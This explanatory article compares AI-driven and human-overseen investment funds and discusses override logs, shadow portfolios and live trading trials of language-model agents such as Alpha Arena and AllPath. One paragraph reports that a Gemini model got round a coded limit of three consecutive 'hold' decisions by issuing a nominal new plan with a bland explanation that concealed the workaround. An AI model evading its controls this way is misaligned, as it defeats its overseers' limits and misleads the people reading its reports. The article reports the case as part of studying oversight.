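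Niang adjusted for risk with four standard models of US share returns, which explained much of the conventional funds' returns but little of the AI funds'. The AI funds may have found something original, or they may have taken risks that models of share prices leave out. After 2013, the AI funds' alpha was smaller but still significant, while none of the other groups had significant alpha.

The results for combined funds, which mix human and automated decisions, are the most relevant to oversight. Such Science reported that these funds did worst of the four groups, and that the researchers inferred that mixing the two works less well than relying mainly on either. In Niang's thesis, however, the systematic funds did worst. Their alpha was the lowest and was never significant, while the combined funds had significant alpha in most models. Both analyses cover 826 funds over the same months,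 so the ranking seems to depend on details of the method.

"Combined" can also describe very different arrangements. One fund might let a person decide when to close the model's trades, while another might give half its money to a model and half to a stock-picker. Only the first provides evidence about overrides, because in the second neither interferes with the other.

### An advantage that faded

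*The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management* (Chen, Sialm and Xu, 2026) is the most recent large comparison. The researchers studied 7,896 US hedge funds from 2005 to 2024 and used a language model to classify the funds' strategy descriptions. They counted a fund as AI-driven only if its description explicitly mentioned AI techniques for making predictions and trading signals. They used each year's descriptions, which makes it harder for a fund to claim retroactively that it used AI.

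AI-driven funds beat other hedge funds by about 50 basis points a month before 2017, but the gap was statistically indistinguishable from zero afterwards, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing* (2026), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research. The monthly advantage shrank by about 6 basis points each year. At that rate, an advantage of 50 basis points around 2010, the middle of the early period, would have disappeared around 2019. The advantage also faded for funds that had adopted AI early, so the arrival of weaker imitators does not fully explain the decline.

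This partly reconciles the study's results with those of Grobys and colleagues, whose sample included many of the good years. Niang also found a smaller advantage in the later half. But the two samples also differ in strategy, since Niang's funds traded mainly US shares, while most of the AI-driven funds in the newer study followed diversified macro strategies.

An investment firm with excellent data and staff might do well with any strategy, so Chen, Sialm and Xu also compared AI-driven funds with other funds at the same firm. The AI-driven funds outperformed the others by about 35 basis points a month. This comparison rules out many differences between firms as explanations, but a firm might still give AI its most promising markets or its best researchers. NBER gives only one figure for this comparison, so it isn't clear whether this advantage has faded too.

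One possible explanation for the decline is that AI funds all found the same signals and competed the profits away. Meng and Chen (2026), in *AI-Driven Alpha Decay*, built a theoretical model in which this happens. They estimate that a signal's half-life, the time it takes to lose half its value, is 18 months at current levels of AI use, compared with five to seven years before AI.

Among funds in the same strategy category, NBER reports an average return correlation of 0.021 between pairs of AI-driven funds and 0.124 between pairs of other funds. This counts against crowding among AI funds, since crowding into the same trades should make their returns move together. It doesn't rule out competition from the rest of the market, because a bank or a high-frequency trader could trade away the same profits without appearing in a hedge fund database. Meng and Chen also assume that AI adoption is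 around 70%, whereas AI-driven funds made up about 2.7% of the hedge funds in the NBER study in 2023.

An August 2025 draft of the paper by Chen, Sialm and Xu reported the opposite, that AI funds moved together more than other funds did. Neither abstract explains the change. *AI-driven investing*, a summary from the University of Melbourne, where Shuang Chen works, refers to performance "when adjusted for risk", which suggests one possible explanation. Suppose two funds each get half of their variance from bond prices and half from unrelated trades. Their returns have a correlation of 0.5, which falls to zero if a researcher first subtracts the effect of bonds. The comparison group also matters, because a set of AI funds that are mostly macro funds may look alike next to hedge funds of every type, but not next to other macro funds. A change in either the risk adjustment or the comparison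 group could have reversed the result, though this is a guess.

The study labels some investment advisers' filings "AI-Autonomous". A language model sorted more than 116,000 regulatory filings from 2012 to 2024 and gave this label to those in which an adviser said that AI directly drives investment decisions. The returns that NBER reports, however, are for the broader group of AI-driven funds. That group could include a fund using signals that a committee must approve, as at Man Numeric, as well as one whose staff have promised not to interfere.

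### Funds that anyone can buy

Results for funds sold to the public are less impressive. *Artificial intelligence in EU investment funds* (2025), a report by the European Union's markets regulator, ESMA, examines funds that promote their use of AI. The number of these funds peaked in 2023, their performance did not differ significantly from that of other funds, and investors had recently been withdrawing money from them. The comparison is based on what funds advertise, so a fund that uses a great deal of machine learning without promoting it would count as an ordinary fund.

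According to Alpha Architect (2024), Rui Chen and Jinjuan Ren studied 15 AI-powered US mutual funds from November 2017 to December 2019. Their database included funds that had closed, which avoids survivorship bias. They concluded that the AI funds had not beaten the market but had beaten similar funds run by people. An investor choosing between active managers would care about the comparison with human-run funds, while one who could buy an index fund would care more about how the AI funds did against the market. Both results are weak evidence because the study covered so few funds over so short a period.

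Wyatt and Smith (2024) counted 11 funds run fully by AI and 43 run partly by it. That division comes closer than most to measuring human involvement, but a couple of unusual funds can determine the average in a group of 11.

Newer funds such as FINQ's AIUP, whose staff agree not to override legal trades, will eventually provide cleaner evidence, but slowly. A fund holding 14 to 20 shares might easily stray from its index by 8% in a typical year. At that level of deviation, a fund that truly beats its index by 3% a year would need about 27 years of returns for its expected t-statistic to reach 1.96. A good or bad first year is therefore almost no evidence about whether people should have been able to intervene.

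### AI used by people who still decide

In *Generative AI and Asset Management*, Sheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied investment companies from early 2016 to mid-2024. People probably still make most of the decisions at these companies. The researchers could not observe managers using ChatGPT, so they inferred a company's reliance on generative AI from how closely its trades followed information that ChatGPT could produce. They also surveyed fund managers to check this measure.

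One study compared how returns changed at adopters and non-adopters of generative AI after ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. For example, if adopters' abnormal returns rose from 1% to 4% while non-adopters' rose from 1% to 1.5%, the estimated effect would be 2.5 points. This method removes any fixed difference between the two groups. The estimated gain for hedge funds was 1.8–3.5% a year in a May 2025 version, 2–4% in an August 2025 version and 3–5% in another version. These estimates overlap but vary too much for any of them to be taken as precise.

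Hedge funds cannot choose when ChatGPT has outages, so outages can help test whether the tool itself raises returns. If it does, the advantage should shrink when ChatGPT is unavailable. Sheng and colleagues ran this test, and the result supported their view that ChatGPT caused at least some of the gain. Without this test, a fund whose analysts were good at reading company reports could be mistaken for one that relied on ChatGPT, because the analysts and ChatGPT would draw similar conclusions from the same text.

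Sheng and colleagues attribute the gains to funds' AI talent and to ChatGPT's strength in analysing information about individual companies. Smaller, younger and less active hedge funds had no significant gains, and neither did investment companies other than hedge funds. These results suggest that the tool needs skilled users. However, the study covers only about 19 months after ChatGPT's launch and does not record who approved the trades.

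Mutual funds may benefit too, over a longer period and from older kinds of AI. Zhang (2024), in *Do Mutual Funds Benefit from the Adoption of AI Technology*, used fund companies' hiring of AI staff to measure their use of AI. The fifth of funds with the most AI hiring beat the fifth with the least by 1.56% a year. Zhang traced the advantage to better stock picking, with no sign of better market timing, and found that these funds favoured companies with a lot of available information. One would expect AI to help with such companies, because a person has trouble reading everything about them.

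Zhang also found that adopting AI had a negligible effect on how often funds replaced their managers. This fits the idea that AI assists managers, but someone can keep the title of portfolio manager while a model makes most of the choices. Hiring is also an imperfect measure because a successful company has more money to recruit AI specialists, so success could be causing some of the hiring. Zhang controlled for other fund characteristics, but controls cannot fully rule this out.

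Xiaowen Hu, a finance professor at Southern Methodist University, and coauthors reached a similar conclusion about mutual funds that use advanced technology to form their portfolios. The best firms use AI alongside human expertise, according to SMU Cox's *Are AI and Big Data Creating Competitive Advantages* (2025). Hu compares firms that are better and worse at using technology, rather than a model that people can override and the same model left alone, so this result does not necessarily contradict the finding that combined hedge funds do worst. Both could be true if people are useful for choosing data and building models but harmful when they interfere with individual trades.

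### Missing funds and generous labels

All of these comparisons include only funds that someone recorded, and funds that do badly are the most likely to disappear. Most of the researchers kept closed funds in their data, but Chuang and Kuan required at least 36 months of returns for their main results, which excludes funds that failed quickly. Harvey and colleagues applied the same rule in their analysis of individual funds, but not to the averages in the table. They acknowledged that the rule might bias the level of performance.

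This bias favours volatile strategies. Suppose two groups of funds have no skill, one group has volatility of 12% and the other 6%, and the half of each group with the worse first year closes. The survivors will have averaged 9.6% and 4.8% above cash in that year. If they earn nothing above cash in the next two years, their three-year averages will be 3.2% and 1.6%. The more volatile group then appears to outperform by 1.6 percentage points a year, or 13 basis points a month. Few real groups lose half their funds in a year, but systematic macro funds were about twice as volatile as discretionary ones, so a smaller bias could account for part of the gap that Chuang and Kuan found.

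Labels also complicate these comparisons, because funds usually write their own descriptions. Pai reported that Preqin said AI can help managers stand out and appeal to investors when raising money is hard, so managers have a reason to mention it even if it matters little to their trades. Chen, Sialm and Xu found no evidence that investors gave funds more money for AI disclosures alone, which may limit how much managers gain by exaggerating. A manager with a valuable machine-learning model might also prefer not to disclose it.

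Estimates of how many hedge funds use AI depend heavily on the definition. *The Impact of AI Talents on Hedge Fund Performance* cites a 2018 BarclayHedge survey in which 56% of hedge fund respondents said they used AI to inform investment decisions. Yet only 2.7% of the hedge funds in Chen, Sialm and Xu's sample counted as AI-driven in 2023. Funds that use AI may have been more willing to answer the survey, but the definition probably explains most of the difference. If so, many funds in the "non-AI" group also used AI, and a comparison between the groups would understate what AI contributes.

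The choice of period can reverse a ranking even if the funds are labelled correctly. Equity long/short funds, which buy some shares and bet against others, gained 17.7% on average in the first half of 2026, against 7% for hedge funds as a whole, according to CNA's *Hedge funds on track for another stellar year on AI boom* (2026). A study of those six months would have made stock-pickers look exceptionally skilled, but fundamental stock-pickers lost 2.9% in the week to 15 October, according to HedgeCo's *Hedge Fund Stock Pickers Lost 2.9% in a Week* (2026).

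People and models can also make the same bets. Goldman Sachs found that from the start of the pandemic to the end of 2025, stock-picking, systematic and multi-strategy funds never all fell by more than 0.8% on the same day. In 2026, they did so three times by mid-October. Harvey and colleagues had found correlations of 0.6–0.9 between systematic and discretionary funds trading the same type of asset. When the two groups overlap this much, small differences in what they hold can determine which performs better.

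### What the studies measure

The results are easier to compare as yearly figures. The middle column shows why a fund counts as more reliant on models or AI.

| Study | What puts a fund in the group | Advantage of the group, in percentage points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Harvey and colleagues | One of six words in its description | 3.3 for macro funds, −0.1 for equity funds |
| Chuang and Kuan | A language model's reading of its description | 2.5 to 3.8 for macro funds, −0.1 to 0.9 for equity funds |
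| Grobys and colleagues | A database entry that it uses AI | At least 6 |
| Chen, Sialm and Xu | AI techniques in its description | About 6 before 2017, none detectable later |
| ESMA | Promoting its use of AI | No significant difference |
| Sheng and colleagues | Trades that follow information ChatGPT could produce | 1.8 to 5, depending on the version |
| Zhang | AI staff hired by its company | 1.6 |

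None of these criteria shows whether a person approves each trade, how often people override the model, or whether anyone can explain its signals. The first two criteria come closest, because a systematic fund by definition has little daily intervention. But Aspect and FINQ would both count as systematic, even though Aspect insists on understanding its signals and FINQ lets its model adjust itself.

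Comparing AI funds with other funds can give the wrong answer about human oversight. Suppose that using AI raises a fund's annual return by 3 percentage points, that removing human approval lowers it by 1 point, and that half of all AI funds have removed human approval. AI funds will then beat the others by 2.5 points on average. A reader who takes "AI fund" to mean "fund with less human involvement" will conclude that human involvement lowers returns, although in this example removing human approval reduced each fund's return by 1 point.

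A firm's level of oversight can also depend on how its model has performed. If a firm lets a model trade alone because the model has already done well, autonomy will look better than it is. If a firm steps in because the model has started to fail, the people who intervened will get blamed for losses that were already coming.

A better test would compare funds that trade the same markets with the same model and differ only in who has to approve the trades. A shadow portfolio can provide this comparison within a single fund, if the firm publishes it. Comparing two funds at one firm, such as Bridgewater, removes some differences between firms, but the funds may still differ in their models and markets as well as in what people are allowed to decide.

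## What one firm's track record can show

Bridgewater runs its flagship fund, Pure Alpha, on rules that people wrote, and a smaller fund, AIA, on rules that a machine works out. The flagship gained far more in 2025. Institutional Investor reported that Pure Alpha 18 Percent gained 34% and AIA Labs 15 gained 11%, while Sen (2025) gave 33% and 11.9% for the year to 29 December. The gap was much smaller the next year. Both funds were up 8.1% after six months, according to CNA's *Bridgewater's flagship macro fund gains 8.1% in first half amid market volatility*. By late September, Pure Alpha had gained 18.4% and AIA 16.4%, according to Reuters' *Bridgewater's flagship macro fund posts double-digit gains this year, sources say*.

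### Bridgewater's two funds at the same risk

Bridgewater calls its flagship the "Pure Alpha 18% Volatility Strategy", so the 18 in the fund's name is its target volatility. The 15 in AIA Labs 15 is presumably also a volatility target. The raw returns therefore partly reflect how much risk each fund's clients chose.

Scaling AIA to Pure Alpha's risk means multiplying its return above cash by 18/15, or 1.2. If cash earned 4% in 2025, AIA's 11% return that year was 7 points above cash. At Pure Alpha's risk, it would have been 8.4 points above cash, for a total return of 12.4%.

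| Period | Pure Alpha | AIA | AIA scaled to 18% target volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 34% | 11% | 12.4% |
| January–June 2026 | 8.1% | 8.1% | 9.3% |
| January–September 2026 | 18.4% | 16.4% | 19.1% |

The adjustment barely affects the gap in 2025 but reverses the ranking in 2026. It is rough, because a fund that targets 18% volatility may have 12% in a quiet year. A proper comparison needs each fund's actual volatility, which none of these reports gives.

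If both funds hit their targets in 2025, their Sharpe ratios were about 1.67 and 0.47. This gap of 1.2 is smaller than its standard error, which is about 1.5 for two unrelated funds over a single year. 2025 was also a good year for this kind of investing. Sen cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that macro funds gained about 15% on average in the first 11 months.

Pure Alpha's returns look very different over other periods. The fund returned less than 3% a year between 2012 and 2024, according to Fortune (2026). Including 2025 raises the average to at most about 5% a year. Institutional Investor correctly reported 11% a year for the three years to the end of 2025.

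AIA's record is too short to be stable. Its annualised return since launch was 11.3% in the CNA report and 13.2% in the Reuters report three months later, so one good quarter added almost two percentage points. Those figures fit a record that starts around December 2023, but clients first invested in July 2024, so the record seems to include Bridgewater's earlier test of the strategy. As with backfilled returns, outsiders would not be quoting these figures if the test had gone badly.

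The two funds also influence each other. Jensen is responsible for both, and Bridgewater says that Pure Alpha uses AIA's insights and tools, while feedback from experienced investors improves the AI. If AIA finds a good trade and Pure Alpha copies it, both funds gain, and the gap between their returns doesn't reflect what the AI contributed. The funds differ in size too. AIA manages about $4.5 billion of the firm's $102 billion, and Bridgewater has returned money to some clients because it expects a smaller pool to be easier to invest well.

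### Renaissance's record and its reputation

Renaissance Technologies, the quantitative firm that James Simons founded, is known for leaving its models alone. Institutional Investor reported that the firm's Medallion fund, which closed to outside investors in 2005, returned 66% a year before fees and 39% after fees from 1988 to 2021. Luck is not a plausible explanation, because even if Medallion's volatility had been 40% a year, an average return of 39% over 34 years would be about five standard errors above the return on cash.

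Much of what else is said about Medallion rests on its reputation. *The Greatest Fund Ever?* (Duprey, 2026) says that the fund keeps winning without Simons, who died in 2024, but Institutional Investor reports returns only up to 2021 and says that little is known about the fund these days. The hands-off policy is just as hard to check. The reported returns do not include a count of overrides, so outsiders cannot tell from them whether staff left the models alone in a crisis such as August 2007, when many quantitative funds lost heavily within days.

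Renaissance's funds for outside investors have a more recent public record. The Renaissance Institutional Equities Fund (RIEF) mainly buys shares and aims to beat the S&P 500 with less volatility. The Renaissance Institutional Diversified Alpha Fund (RIDA) trades shares with a volatility target. In the table, the figures for 2024 and October 2025 come from Institutional Investor. The November figures come from Taub (2025), *Renaissance’s Public Funds Stage Double-Digit Comeback in November*, and the 2026 figures come from Hedgeweek's *Renaissance Technologies gains 6% in October as hedge fund peers suffer losses*.

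| Period | RIEF | RIDA |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | +22.7% | +15.6% |
| October 2025 | −14.4% | −15.6% |
| November 2025 | +12.7% | More than +12% |
| January–October 2026 | +12.3% | +22.4% |

These figures come from databases and unnamed people, and they don't always agree. A 7.5% loss for the year through October 2025 followed by a 12.65% gain works out to a 4.2% gain, but Taub put RIEF's gain for the year at 2.34%. The sources may have been describing different share classes.

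If Renaissance leaves all its models alone, that policy cannot explain why Medallion did so much better than RIEF, whose 22.7% return in 2024 was its best since 2011. The funds' different strategies are a more likely explanation. Medallion trades over short periods in several kinds of asset, while RIEF and RIDA can hold large positions in individual shares that the firm warns may be hard to exit quickly without moving the price.

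RIEF's swings in October and November 2025 also show how much one override can matter. If someone had halved every position at the end of October, RIEF would have ended November 9.0% below its September level instead of 3.6% below. If the losses had continued, the same decision would have looked wise. According to News Anyway's *Quant Hedge Funds July Outperformance Laid Bare as Rivals Stumble* (2026), the fund lost money over the first six months of 2026 and then gained 9.2% in July, which anyone who switched it off in June would have missed.

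### How long a record has to be

J. D. Jobson and Bob Korkie published a test for the difference between two Sharpe ratios in 1981, and Christoph Memmel corrected its formula in 2003. The test statistic is

z = (S₁ − S₂) / √V, where V = [2(1 − ρ) + ½(S₁² + S₂² − 2ρ²S₁S₂)] / T

S₁ and S₂ are the two funds' monthly Sharpe ratios, ρ is the correlation between their monthly returns, and T is the number of months. The usual threshold of 1.96 applies to z. The first term in the square brackets reflects uncertainty about the funds' average returns, and the second, which is usually much smaller, reflects uncertainty about their volatility.

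Suppose the funds' true annual Sharpe ratios are 0.8 and 1.0. Dividing by √12 gives monthly ratios of 0.231 and 0.289, a difference of 0.058. If the funds' returns are unrelated, ρ is zero and the expression in square brackets comes to 2.068. Setting z to 1.96 and solving for T gives about 2,380 months, or 199 years.

A correlation of 0.8 cuts this to 41 years, because funds that hold similar positions share much of their luck, and the shared luck cancels out in the comparison.

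| Correlation between the funds | Years until a gap of 0.2 is significant | Years for an 80% chance of a significant result | Sharpe ratio of the difference in returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 199 | 406 | 0.14 |
| 0.8 | 41 | 84 | 0.32 |
| 0.95 | 10 | 21 | 0.63 |
| 0.99 | 2.2 | 4.5 | 1.41 |

The second column assumes that the measured Sharpe ratios equal the true ones. In practice the measured gap will be smaller than the true gap about half the time, so after 199 years the test has only an even chance of detecting the true gap. The third column shows how long an investor must wait for a better chance.

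The last column gives the Sharpe ratio of the difference between two equally volatile funds, treated as an investment in itself. It helps explain why the waits are so short at the bottom of the table. A correlation of 0.99 leaves very little room for the funds to differ, so their Sharpe ratios can be 0.2 apart only if whatever sets the funds apart is an excellent strategy in its own right, with a Sharpe ratio of 1.41.

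More frequent data hardly helps. Daily returns provide about 21 times as many observations as monthly ones, but each is correspondingly less informative about the average return. For unrelated funds, switching from monthly to daily returns shortens the wait only from 199 years to 192.

The formula assumes that each month's returns are independent of earlier ones and follow a bell curve, and that the funds' average returns, volatilities and correlation never change. Real funds break all of these assumptions. For example, a strategy that makes small gains and occasionally suffers a huge loss can have a very high Sharpe ratio for years before the loss. The formula also assumes that the investor chose the two funds before seeing their results. People talk about Medallion because it did so well, so it is a poor test of whether hands-off funds do better in general.

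AIA has less than three years of returns. If its returns were uncorrelated with Pure Alpha's, the two Sharpe ratios would have to differ by about 1.7 over that time for the gap to be statistically significant. At a correlation of 0.8, a gap of nearly 0.8 would be enough, but an advantage that large would be extraordinary if it lasted.

### When the model keeps changing

Few models stay the same for even ten years. Bridgewater says its AIA systems learn continuously, including from their own live performance. A model that a firm retrains every quarter goes through 40 versions in ten years. Each version has a live record of only three months, and the one an investor buys today has hardly any.

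A multi-year average can hide a switch to a worse model. Suppose a model earns 10% a year above cash with 10% volatility for four years, and its replacement earns nothing above cash in the fifth. The five-year Sharpe ratio is still about 0.8, even though the current model may be worthless.

A firm can fairly reply that investors are buying the retraining procedure, not any single version of the model. If the procedure stays fixed, its record accumulates, and the firm can extend that record with a walk-forward test. The firm goes back to, say, 2010, trains the model only on data available then, records the trades it would have made over the next quarter, and repeats the process up to the present.

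This argument fails when people change the procedure, for example by replacing a statistical model with a language model. Basak reported in 2024 that the AIA fund would broaden to include models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity. Lookahead bias makes a walk-forward test of such models unreliable, since the training data of a model trained in 2026 includes information about the pandemic of 2020. Every time a supplier replaces its model, part of the fund's record no longer describes the system in use.

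A firm can partly remedy this by keeping a frozen copy of each old version and letting it trade on paper beside its replacement. The two will probably make many of the same trades, so their returns should be highly correlated, and comparing them takes much less time than comparing separate funds. The firm may not be able to do this with a supplier's model once the supplier withdraws it.

### When the record depends on people

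Overrides cause a different problem, because part of the record is then due to whoever made them. Suppose a fund earns 9% a year above cash, of which 6 points come from the model and 3 from one trader's overrides. An investor who expects 9% will be disappointed if the trader leaves. But the same 9% could also come from a model that earned 12 points and a trader who lost 3, in which case investors should be pleased if the trader leaves.

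The people behind a fund's record can change quickly, as they did at Pure Alpha. Founder Ray Dalio stopped making its investment decisions in 2020, and an investment committee took over. Bridgewater went through a major restructuring in 2023, and in 2024 Jensen became personally responsible for Pure Alpha and AIA. Most of the weak years from 2012 to 2024 therefore came before the arrangement that produced the 34% return. The new people may be better, but Bridgewater also cut the amount of money it managed and changed its tools, so the returns alone cannot show which change helped.

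A backtest cannot supply the missing evidence on overrides. A firm can rerun a model on prices from March 2020, but it cannot rerun a trader's decision about whether to sell, because the trader now knows how the pandemic turned out. The firm can turn a trader's habit into a rule, such as "halve all positions after a monthly loss of 4%", and test that, but once the software applies the rule automatically, the rule is part of the model and no longer an override.

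### Logging overrides and running a shadow portfolio

The remedy is to log every override when it happens and to keep a shadow portfolio. A useful log entry gives the model's version, the order it proposed, the order that went to the market, who changed it and why, and when the override should end. For the copper trade, it might record that version 14 proposed buying $3 million, a trader cut the order to $1.5 million because of the next day's strike vote in Chile, and the full position should be restored if the miners vote to keep working. The trader has to write this before the result is known, because a trader who writes it afterward can present a lucky guess as knowledge about Chilean mines.

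The shadow portfolio needs its own running account. If a trader blocks a purchase on Monday, the model may propose it again on Tuesday because the fund still doesn't own the copper. Counting the blocked purchase twice would exaggerate the effect of the override. A model that learns from live results also needs a separate copy for the shadow portfolio, since the overrides would otherwise change what it learns. Trading costs are harder to estimate because the shadow orders never reach the market, where a large fund's orders would have moved prices.

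Suppose a shadow portfolio has these monthly returns over a year, in percent: 2, −1, 3, 1, −4, −5, 6, 2, −1, 3, 1, 2. Cash earns nothing. People at the fund override the model twice. After the loss in May, they halve every position for June and July, so the fund loses 2.5% instead of 5% and then gains 3% instead of 6%. In September, someone spots a data error and blocks the resulting trade, so the fund breaks even instead of losing 1%.

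| Version of the year | Return (sum of months) | Annual volatility | Sharpe ratio | Largest drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow portfolio, no overrides | 9.0% | 10.7% | 0.84 | 8.8% |
| Halving positions only | 8.5% | 8.0% | 1.06 | 6.4% |
| Blocking the data error only | 10.0% | 10.5% | 0.95 | 8.8% |
| Actual fund, both overrides | 9.5% | 7.9% | 1.21 | 6.4% |

Without the log, the people who halved the positions could take credit for a better return that came entirely from catching the data error. Halving the positions lowered the return by half a percentage point, but it also reduced volatility enough to raise the Sharpe ratio, so whether it was a good decision depends on what the fund's investors wanted.

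The smaller drawdown is less impressive than it looks. A fund that held 74% of the model's positions all year would have had the same volatility as the actual fund and a largest drawdown of 6.5%, without anyone making decisions after January. But it would have returned only 6.6%, about three percentage points less than the fund earned with overrides. Comparing the fund with a shadow portfolio at the same risk avoids crediting people for merely trading less.

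One year is still too short to establish a difference between the actual fund and its shadow. Their correlation is 0.94, and by Memmel's formula the gap of 0.36 between their Sharpe ratios has a standard error of about 0.36. If the same pattern continued, the gap would become significant after about four years. That is a long time to wait before judging a trader, but comparing two separate funds would take decades or centuries.

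No large quantitative firm appears to have published a shadow portfolio alongside its returns. Firms have a fair reason to keep a complete log private, since it could reveal valuable signals to rivals. A firm could still publish yearly totals for each type of override. It would have to commit to this before the year began, because otherwise it would be tempted to publish only the good years.

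## Live trials of AI trading agents

Large firms keep their override logs private, but several start-ups and researchers have let language-model agents trade in public and published the results. Most of these trials test whether a model can make money without help. A small one called AllPath also compared results with and without requiring a person to approve the agent's changes to its own rules.

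### Why old prices are a poor test

Lookahead bias makes any backtest of a language model unreliable, because the model may have been trained on text about the prices it is supposed to predict. Cleaning the price data cannot remove the bias, since the information is inside the model. This is one reason live trading contests have multiplied, according to ThinkAdvisor (2026).

Even a little memorization can distort a backtest. Suppose a model bets once a day on whether the market will rise, wins or loses the same amount each time, and is right 52% of the time. Its Sharpe ratio is about 0.6. If it has also memorized the outcome for one day in ten, it will be right 56.8% of the time in the backtest, with a Sharpe ratio of about 2.2.

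JPMorgan strategists designed an AI agent that sorts market conditions into four types and picks a portfolio for each. MarketWatch recreated it in July 2026 with four models, and the portfolios beat a standard mix of 60% shares and 40% bonds. But *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (Naja, Odtallah and colleagues, 2026) reports MarketWatch's warning that a model can recognise episodes such as 2008 or the pandemic even when the dates are hidden.

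In *Quant-Arena* (Qian, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), nine models wrote strategies for mainland Chinese shares using feedback from 2022 and 2023. Each model then settled on one final strategy, which the study tested on withheld data from 2024. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored highest, but no model beat an equal-weighted holding of the whole market. This failure is more convincing because the models may well have read about 2024 during training, which should have helped them. However, one year is a short test.

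A live trial tests a model on prices that cannot have been in its training data. It can also include real fees and the difficulty of getting orders filled. But a live record grows by only one day at a time, so it can take decades to tell whether two separate strategies perform differently.

### Alpha Arena

The best-known live trial is Alpha Arena, run by the start-up Nof1. In its first season, from 18 October to 3 November 2025, six models each received $10,000 of real money to trade cryptocurrency futures without human intervention. According to Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, software sent each model recent prices and technical indicators, but no news, every two or three minutes and prompted it for a decision. To trade, a model also had to give a short justification, a confidence score and a plan for when to exit.

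In one trade, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about $10,300 in its account and used borrowed money to buy 0.62 bitcoin at $108,026 per bitcoin, a position worth about 6.5 times the account. The model planned to sell if the price rose to $111,000 or fell to $106,361. A fall to the lower price, about 1.5%, would have lost it about a tenth of its money. Over nearly 16 hours, the software prompted the model for 443 more decisions, and it kept the position each time until the price reached $111,000. A person approving every decision would have had to respond about every two minutes throughout that period.

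Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026) gives the final results. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max gained 22.3% and DeepSeek v3.1 gained 4.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 30.8%, Grok 4 lost 45.3%, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 56.7% and GPT-5 lost 62.7%.

The ranking is weak evidence of skill, because six equally skilled models could easily have finished this far apart. Bitcoin's volatility was 47.5% a year in the period that Naja and colleagues studied. At that volatility, the return over 17 days on a Bitcoin position five times the size of the account has a standard deviation of about 51% of the account.

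Fees better explain why most of them lost. Gemini traded 238 times and Qwen only 43. Naja and colleagues assume that opening and closing a position on the same exchange costs 0.09%. At that rate, 238 trades, each the size of the whole account, would use up about 21% of it, and 43 trades about 4%. Borrowing multiplies both figures. After fees dominated its early test runs, Nof1 had rewritten the instructions to encourage fewer, larger trades.

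The next round, Season 1.5, began on 20 November 2025 and lasted two weeks. Eight models traded tokens that track US technology shares in four separate contests, starting each with $10,000. One contest had no extra conditions, one required strict limits on losses, one let models see their rivals' results, and one allowed high leverage. Six of the 32 results were profitable, and the models together lost about a third of the $320,000. SUI Group, an investor in Nof1, attributed the 32 results to both seasons, but the eight models in Season 1.5's four contests would account for all 32.

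Four of the six profits came from one model. ForkLog's *AI Model Grok 4.2 Triumphs in Trading Tournament* quotes Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, as saying Grok 4.20 made money in all four contests and gained 12% on average. The other seven models therefore profited in only two of 28 attempts and lost roughly 40% on average. But all four contests covered the same shares over the same two weeks, so Grok's four profits are much weaker evidence of skill than four profits in different markets would be.

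Nof1's observations about the models' behaviour may be more useful to someone supervising an agent. Several models misread price data listed from newest to oldest, even when the instructions explained the order. Qwen routinely reported the highest confidence and GPT-5 the lowest, but their confidence appeared unrelated to their results. Nof1 had told the models to link position size to confidence, so these scores helped determine how much money was at risk.

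In one test version, Nof1 limited a Gemini model to three "hold" decisions in a row. The model's internal reasoning contained complaints that it could not hold a fourth time. The model then broke the sequence by issuing a new trading plan with a bland explanation, and went back to holding. The coded limit had worked as written, and a person who read only the explanation would have noticed nothing odd.

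All of this describes models from late 2025, which several newer generations have since replaced. In October 2025 Nof1 said it was close to finalising Season 2, but Sina reported on 27 November 2026 that the season had not started. Nof1 plans to focus on its own models, with web search and more time to reason, so even Season 2 may not show how well the latest general-purpose models trade.

### Other trials in 2026

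*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) follows 3,505 accounts for 21 days in February and March. Members of the public funded the accounts with real cryptocurrency and wrote instructions for a Qwen model, which traded 12 "memecoins", cryptocurrencies based on jokes. Each agent ran about once every 14 minutes on average. A second group traded from June to August, mostly with imaginary money. Neither group showed any ability to predict prices, and the second lost money and did worse than a benchmark of retail traders.

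The blog Flat Circle tracked 11 trading contests between AI models. ThinkAdvisor reports that at least one model made money in every contest, but the median model did so in only two. The first result is not very surprising, because if eight models each have a 25% chance of profiting by luck, and their results are unrelated, there is a 90% chance that at least one will profit.

Models have done better at narrower tasks. The investment firm Intelligent Alpha gives ten models company filings, analysts' forecasts and a limited number of web searches, and asks them to predict the direction of earnings estimates. In the fourth quarter of 2025, the best model was right 68% of the time. Correct predictions don't translate directly into profit, because share prices may already reflect the news.

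Public trials probably understate what a well-equipped firm could do. Jim Moran, who writes Flat Circle, told Bloomberg that the same agents should perform better inside a top hedge fund, with its private research and better execution. Successful agents may also never appear in a public contest. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, wrote that once such strategies work, "you will not hear about it for a while."

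### AllPath, with and without approval

Public contests usually forbid human intervention, so they cannot show what a human reviewer would add. *AllPath* (Zhang and Li, 2026) describes a personal trading agent that ran under two approval policies. Tian Zhang, the first author, operated the agent. It traded US shares and options in a paper account, with live prices but imaginary money.

Each AllPath strategy is a file containing a thesis (the reason to hold a stock) and rules such as "sell everything if the price falls below $170". During market hours, ordinary software checks the rules against prices every 15 to 60 minutes, without using a language model. At night, Claude Opus 5 reviews the day and may propose changes to the thesis and rules. It cannot change which trades need approval or switch a strategy on or off.

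The two policies differed in how these nightly changes took effect, not in who approved trades. Zhang approved 11 of the 12 stock orders that needed permission, and the rest executed automatically under the rules.

| | Approval required | Changes applied automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2026 | 11–27 August | 27 August–2 October |
| Changes proposed by the nightly review | 6 | 56 |
| Changes vetoed by Zhang | 2 | None |
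| Changes rejected by coded checks | None | None |
| Time until a decision or automatic change | Median of 8.8 hours | About two minutes |

One of the four changes that Zhang approved fixed a serious mistake that the agent had found itself. An Nvidia strategy was supposed to buy more only while the stock made up less than 12% of the portfolio. But the system measured weights as decimals, with 20% as 0.2, so the weight was always below 12 and the limit had no effect.

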